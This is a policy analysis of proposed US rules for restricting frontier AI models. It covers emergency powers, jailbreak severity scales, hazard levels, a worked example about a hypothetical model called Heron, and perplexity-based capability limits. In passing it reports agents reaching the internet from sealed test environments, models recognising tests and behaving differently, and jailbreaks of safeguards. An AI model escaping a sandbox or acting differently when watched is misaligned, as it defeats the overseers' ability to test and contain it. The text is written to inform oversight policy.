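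The exclusivity rule also protects only models above the compute threshold. If Fable 5 had used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, Commerce could not have issued an emergency order under Section 8, but that section would not have stopped the department from using export law. A developer could therefore have fewer protections for a smaller model than for a larger one.

### Where the bills stand

Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on July 23. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework, so AI companies remained subject to state laws and general statutes. Rep. Lieu said in an August interview that Congress needed to pass his bill "this year" (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

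The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). A safety group had objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported in June (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The narrower bill adds strong emergency powers but would still bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as targets.

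This would replace California rules already in force with federal ones that are stricter in some respects, such as the 72-hour reporting deadline. But the state could no longer lower its own compute threshold for those duties if 10²⁶ operations stopped covering the most capable models, and the federal threshold could only go up.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In early December there was no public sign that either chamber had passed the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act, and Anthropic's proposal was still a draft. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

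## What would a clearer threshold look like?

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act specifies a test that officials must run before they stop a model. Several other proposals would partly fill that gap, mostly by specifying who does the testing and what actions can follow, but they leave the cut-off for someone else to choose.

### The main proposals

In June, Amazon's chief executive took a warning about Fable 5 directly to senior officials, but no office was permanently responsible for checking it. CNAS proposes giving that responsibility to CAISI and the NSA. They would receive every jailbreak report, reproduce the attack, share the result across government and approve any public disclosure. They would also meet developers monthly to compare the current strength of attacks and defences.

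Monthly meetings may be warranted because the balance between attack and defence can change within weeks. By January 2026, testers had made 198,000 attempts to break Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. In February UK AISI developed a stronger attack method, and by April it could break GPT-5.5's safeguards within hours.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes changes to Executive Order 14409. According to the paper, the order lets the NSA director both set the standard and judge each model against it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. But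 the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose them, so they would probably be better at catching a faulty test than at resisting an official who wanted a particular answer.

The same paper recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, publish criteria for trusted partners. A water company could then find out whether it qualifies for early access to a model.

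*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that the government agree on its responses before a crisis. Intelligence officials would track measurable signs that foreign rivals' models were approaching a dangerous level. Each sign would have a planned response, such as stronger export controls or more spending on automated cyber defence. Separately, an AI incident above a set severity would activate a council that could quickly call in vetted outside experts.

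A threshold that officials can't measure precisely is well suited to convening the council, because crossing it leads only to a meeting. A false alarm would waste some experts' time, whereas a mistaken suspension could cut off millions of customers. However, the memo doesn't specify which signs, or what level of severity, would trigger a meeting.

Better testing won't help much if officials still have to stretch export law to act on the results. Rasser therefore wants Congress to create a review agency and, as a separate step, a narrow emergency power for it to use. The government would bear the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. He sets out four levels of response:

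- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer patches the model and monitors its use.
- For moderate help with misuse, the developer limits access and keeps more detailed logs.
- For a high-risk capability behind safeguards that users can bypass, the agency imposes temporary restrictions.
- For an acute threat to national security, it issues an emergency order and starts a classified review.

Critics expect such an agency to end up serving either the industry or the president. To prevent this, Rasser would give its leaders fixed, staggered terms, make staff wait before joining a company they have regulated, use several competing evaluators, and fund the agency with public money instead of industry fees. Funding may be the bigger obstacle. He reports that CAISI has received about $30 million in total since 2024, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped version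 would need $84 million a year.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 policy paper that names no author, proposes a common hazard scale for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish the levels and the safeguards each level requires.

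The paper also proposes placing federal examiners inside the leading AI companies, much as the Pentagon stations inspectors in weapons factories. In late June, an examiner at OpenAI could have asked why an ExploitGym run was continuing after agents had reached the internet.

### The nuclear and biosafety scales

The hazard scale draws on two older ones. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into three categories by how far serious harm from an accident could reach. An accident at a Category 1 facility, such as a large reactor, could seriously affect people beyond the site. In Category 2, the serious effects would stay on the site, and in Category 3, close to the material.

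For the two lower categories, the department publishes a threshold quantity for each radioactive material, based on the radiation dose that a release could cause. If a building holds several materials, the operator divides each amount by its threshold and adds up the results. A building with 0.5 of one threshold and 0.6 of another has a total of 1.1, so it falls into the category even though neither material would put it there alone. The operator can't use alarms or air filters to lower the category, but they count later, in a safety analysis that the department has to approve.

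Biosafety levels rely more on judgement. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health describe four levels of laboratory containment. Level 1 is for microbes that don't usually make healthy adults ill, and people can work with them on an open bench. Level 4 is for agents such as Ebola, and requires sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply. The level also depends on the work, since growing a large amount of a virus can require more protection than testing one blood sample.

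The nuclear method of rating the hazard before considering the safeguards would suit AI. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would get the same hazard level because they share an underlying model. Examiners would then check whether each product's safeguards were strong enough for that level.

The comparison is weakest on measurement. An operator can weigh plutonium, and better tools don't change the result, whereas a model's score can rise when testers give it more tokens or new software. Anthropic loosely modelled its 2023 safety levels on biosafety levels, and by 2026 it had found pre-set levels too ambiguous. A government scale would face the same difficulty, but it would at least require the same safeguards from every company at each level.

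The table compares the five proposals with the five parts of a complete threshold. None of them supplies a cut-off.

| Proposal | Quantity | Test | Cut-off | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing jailbreak process | Severity on four axes | CAISI and the NSA reproduce the attack | None | US government | Anything from a patch to loss of public access |
| Warning signs | Rivals' progress; severity of incidents | Not specified | Not specified | Intelligence officials, with CAISI and others | Planned responses; a council of experts |
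| Outside assessors | Cyber ability | Classified benchmark, with outside assessors | Still secret | Federal agencies | Early government access, as now |
| Review agency | Security risk | 30-day review, or 72 hours in an emergency | Four levels in words | New agency, subject to the courts | A response for each level |
| Hazard scale | Danger from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Checks by resident examiners | Due within six months | Several federal agencies | Safeguards for each level |

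### Design choices

#### Absolute or marginal capability?

Absolute and marginal capability suit different decisions. If a model can take over a company network, its developer should guard the weights closely even if rival models can do the same. But a decision to withdraw the model should depend on its marginal capability, because withdrawal would do little if attackers could switch to an equally capable rival.

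Critics of fixed thresholds object that they go out of date quickly. A threshold set at finishing The Last Ones would have been outdated within months. Each threshold could therefore have an expiry date, perhaps after six months, when officials would have to justify keeping it or set a new one. If most new models had exceeded the old threshold, officials could make the matching safeguards routine and reserve closer review for models that stood out.

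#### One score or several?

The Energy Department can add up fractions of the thresholds for different materials because it bases them all on radiation dose. AI has no common unit for a cyber range score and a jailbreak. An average would also hide important differences. Suppose a regulator scores hacking ability and weakness of safeguards from 0 to 100 and averages them. A model that is very good at hacking but has excellent safeguards (90 and 10) would get 50, the same as a model with mediocre hacking ability and mediocre safeguards (50 and 50).

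The first model's weights need close protection because a thief could remove the safeguards. The second model may need only a patch. A table that keeps the scores separate can list a different response for each model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) likewise has separate sections for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research.

#### A line or a band?

With a single cut-off of 50%, a model that scores 51% faces a restriction and one that scores 49% does not, even though chance could easily explain the difference. A regulator could instead treat any score whose margin of error includes 50% as unclear, and respond with more tests.

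A band also gives developers less reason to game the threshold, because a model trained to score 49% gets extra tests instead of passing automatically. But the rule has to state what happens during those tests, or officials could use them to delay a release indefinitely. A reasonable default would be to keep a released model on sale while testing continues, and to hold back an unreleased one for a fixed number of days.

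#### Public rules and secret questions

The security company Gray Swan already publishes the methods behind its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and scores for 78 model releases, while keeping the test items private so that they stay out of training data. In November, the tracker gave Google's Gemini 4 Neon a score of 5.7% for chemical misuse, the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4%. If a company can publish this much without giving away its questions, the NSA should be able to publish more than it does.

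Keeping test questions private stops a model from memorising the answers, but it can still recognise a test and behave differently. Rosen and Covino list this among the main weaknesses of current evaluations. Testers can guard against it by disguising test tasks as ordinary work and by comparing the model's scores with what its users have seen it do.

#### The same test on rival models

An official who hears that one model is easy to jailbreak needs to know whether its rivals are harder to jailbreak. The AI safety organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, but an attacker could jailbreak either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than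 $300.

FAR.AI published this comparison four weeks after Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, so it doesn't show how the safeguards compared in June. A model that survives this test also isn't necessarily secure, since researchers have reported a universal jailbreak of Sol elsewhere. Still, the government singled out a model whose safeguards, at least by July, were much stronger than those of two rivals that stayed on sale. A similar comparison in June would have shown officials whether Fable 5's safeguards were unusually weak.

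FAR.AI also proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defences that developers already use in their products, so no company could call it impossible to meet. But such a standard can't include a defence that nobody has adopted yet, even if the danger warrants one.

#### Deadlines, appeals and expiry

A deadline makes a restriction easier to plan for, but not necessarily shorter. Under Rasser's proposal, an emergency order could last about a month before officials had to issue their full written decision, whereas the June controls lasted 18 days. Rasser argues that the 72-hour emergency review is realistic because CAISI could draw on the more than 40 evaluations it has already done.

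He also expects the 30-day review before release to add little delay, since it would mostly run alongside the developer's own safety tests. That is plausible if the agency gets a nearly finished model, but a developer that changed its safeguards in the third week might need some of the tests repeated.

A useful notice has to identify the finding, the test and the change that would end the restriction. Anthropic says the June 12 letter gave it none of this information. An appeal should go to someone other than the official who issued the order. Automatic expiry gives officials a reason to finish their work on time, because they otherwise lose the restriction. A developer could exploit this by withholding records until the restriction expires, so the countdown should pause while the developer owes the government information.

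### A worked example

Suppose a developer has released a model called Heron. Every cut-off and deadline in this example is illustrative.

- **Range score:** Testers give Heron one attempt at each of 40 simulated company networks with working alarms. It takes over 24 of them, or 60%, with a 95% interval of 45% to 74%.
- **Jailbreak severity:** A researcher reports a technique that gets Heron to carry out parts of an attack that no freely available model can manage. CAISI reproduces it and rates it Medium.
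- **Access policy:** Anyone with an email address and a payment card can use Heron, including through its programming interface.
- **Incident record:** During a test, an agent running on Heron reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. The developer stopped the test and reported it the same day.

The severity rating could come from Anthropic's draft scale or from one that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the forum's scale to CVSS, the system security teams use to score software flaws. The forum's scale grades a jailbreak on the capability it adds, its scope and how easily someone could use it.

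The regulator has published this decision table:

| Range result | No jailbreak above Low | Medium jailbreak | High or Critical jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval entirely below 50% | No action | Patch | Patch and verified access |
| Interval includes 50% | More testing | Patch and more testing | Patch, verified access and more testing |
| Interval entirely above 50% | Monitoring | Patch and verified access | Suspension |

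If the public version of a model has broken into a real system and could do it again, the case moves one column to the right. Heron's near miss happened in a sealed test and harmed nobody, so it leads to an inspection of the developer's test environment and doesn't affect the public product.

Heron starts in the middle of the table. The developer gets 14 days to patch the jailbreak, and Heron stays on sale while testers try another 160 networks. At the $85 per attempt that UK AISI reported for Claude Opus 4.6, the extra attempts would cost about $13,600, although building the networks would cost more.

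Heron takes over 96 of the new networks, for a total of 120 out of 200. Its score is still 60%, but the interval has narrowed to 53–67%, so the whole range is now above the cut-off. (If the networks closely resemble one another, the true uncertainty is larger.) Heron moves down to the bottom row, where the response is a patch and verified access.

Until outside testers confirm that the patch works, only customers who have proved their identity can use Heron through the API or give it tools. Everyone else can still chat with it. Requiring verification only for dangerous requests wouldn't work here, because a classifier would have to recognise those requests and the jailbreak may get past it. If the developer had already verified everyone who uses the API or tools, Heron would need only the patch.

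If CAISI instead found that the jailbreak gets Heron through complete attacks rather than parts of them, and rated it High, the response would become suspension, even with the same range score, access policy and incident record. Because a one-step change in severity makes that difference, the regulator should have two teams rate the jailbreak separately before it acts. If the teams disagree, the regulator could require verified access until they settle the rating.

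#### What happens to defenders?

A suspension would also take Heron away from people who use it to find and fix flaws. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief advantage and should get advanced models before similar hacking abilities become widespread. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells those models, but the June order did cut off Mythos 5's partners, who were using it for defensive work.

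The regulator could therefore define suspension as the end of public access and let approved defenders keep using the model. Commerce did something similar on June 26, when it restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 organisations. But they had waited two weeks, and a small security firm overlooked when the list was drawn up would have waited longer. The regulator should open applications before an emergency, and if it published its criteria for trusted partners, such a firm would know whether to apply.

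#### What if a foreign model can do the same?

Suppose a Chinese developer then publishes the weights of a model that can do everything the Heron jailbreak unlocked. The jailbreak no longer adds any capability, so its severity falls to None. Heron moves to the left-hand column, and the regulator lifts the suspension and monitors it.

Suspending Heron would now do little to stop attackers, who could download the other model, so the restriction has disappeared even though the world has become more dangerous. The government would do more good by helping likely victims secure their systems, which CNAS recommends as a broader response to serious jailbreaks.

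The rule creates a bad incentive, since one careless release could free every developer from restriction. Officials should at least demand strong evidence that the two models are equivalent. The foreign model would have to match Heron on the hardest tasks the jailbreak unlocked, not on a simple exploit that even older models can write. Rasser hopes allied governments will eventually recognise one another's security reviews and then align their export controls. That would reduce the problem among allies but wouldn't bind China.

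The same reasoning applies to Fable 5. If Anthropic was right that other public models could match everything in the Amazon report, the severity was None, and this table would have led at most to monitoring or more testing.

### Would a limit on perplexity be simpler?

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on a series of capability limits and to have safeguards in place before they pass each one. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

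Testers give each token the same logarithmic penalty that developers use in distillation. The average penalty is the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a better model has a lower perplexity. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely tokens.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's abilities come from learning to predict, and that developers mainly harness what this training produces. It proposes shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it also falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to train.

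#### Comparing two companies

Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. The first divides the passage into 250 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.8 and its perplexity is about 2.2. The second divides it into 200 tokens, so its loss per token is 1.0 and its perplexity is about 2.7. A rule that stopped models with a perplexity below 2.5 would stop the first and allow the second, even though they predict the passage equally well.

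Testers can fix this by dividing the penalty by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would still have to agree on which text to use, because a model trained mostly on computer code will predict code better than novels.

Even one company's figures may not be consistent over time. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI's published curve may not account for a change in how its models divide text. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement, though the post expresses doubt about this.

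#### What perplexity misses

In his reply, Kaplan objected that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable. It leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning.

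Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar perplexity, though they came out almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5, which predicted text better, but allowed GPT-5.2, a far more capable model.

Kaplan also warned that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. He added that developers could use the wait to look for better training methods, so capabilities might jump once the limit rose.

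Developers could also game the perplexity measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary English badly and so appear weaker than it was. An auditor who could inspect the training data would probably notice such a crude trick, but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

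Pachocki himself acknowledges several of these difficulties, including the lack of a known floor for perplexity. The floor must be above 1 because some text is impossible to predict, but nobody knows how far above, so a drop from 2.0 to 1.9 could be a small step or most of the remaining progress.

The more basic problem for a government deciding whether to restrict a product is that perplexity describes only the underlying model, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have the same score. That score would not reflect the Amazon jailbreak, the users or the record of incidents.

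#### Where it could help

Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow AI development, and that it could be part of a larger system. Anthropic has suggested different measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are closer to Kaplan's main worry, AI that improves itself without human oversight. But companies could easily count "research performed by AI" in different ways, so Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check its figures.

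Perplexity may be most useful as an early warning. A developer can measure it once pretraining ends, before the model has learned to work as an agent. A regulator could require cyber tests during the next stage of training for any model that predicts an agreed set of texts better than every model tested so far. A developer that gamed the measure would avoid these early tests, but its model would still have to undergo the range and jailbreak tests before release.
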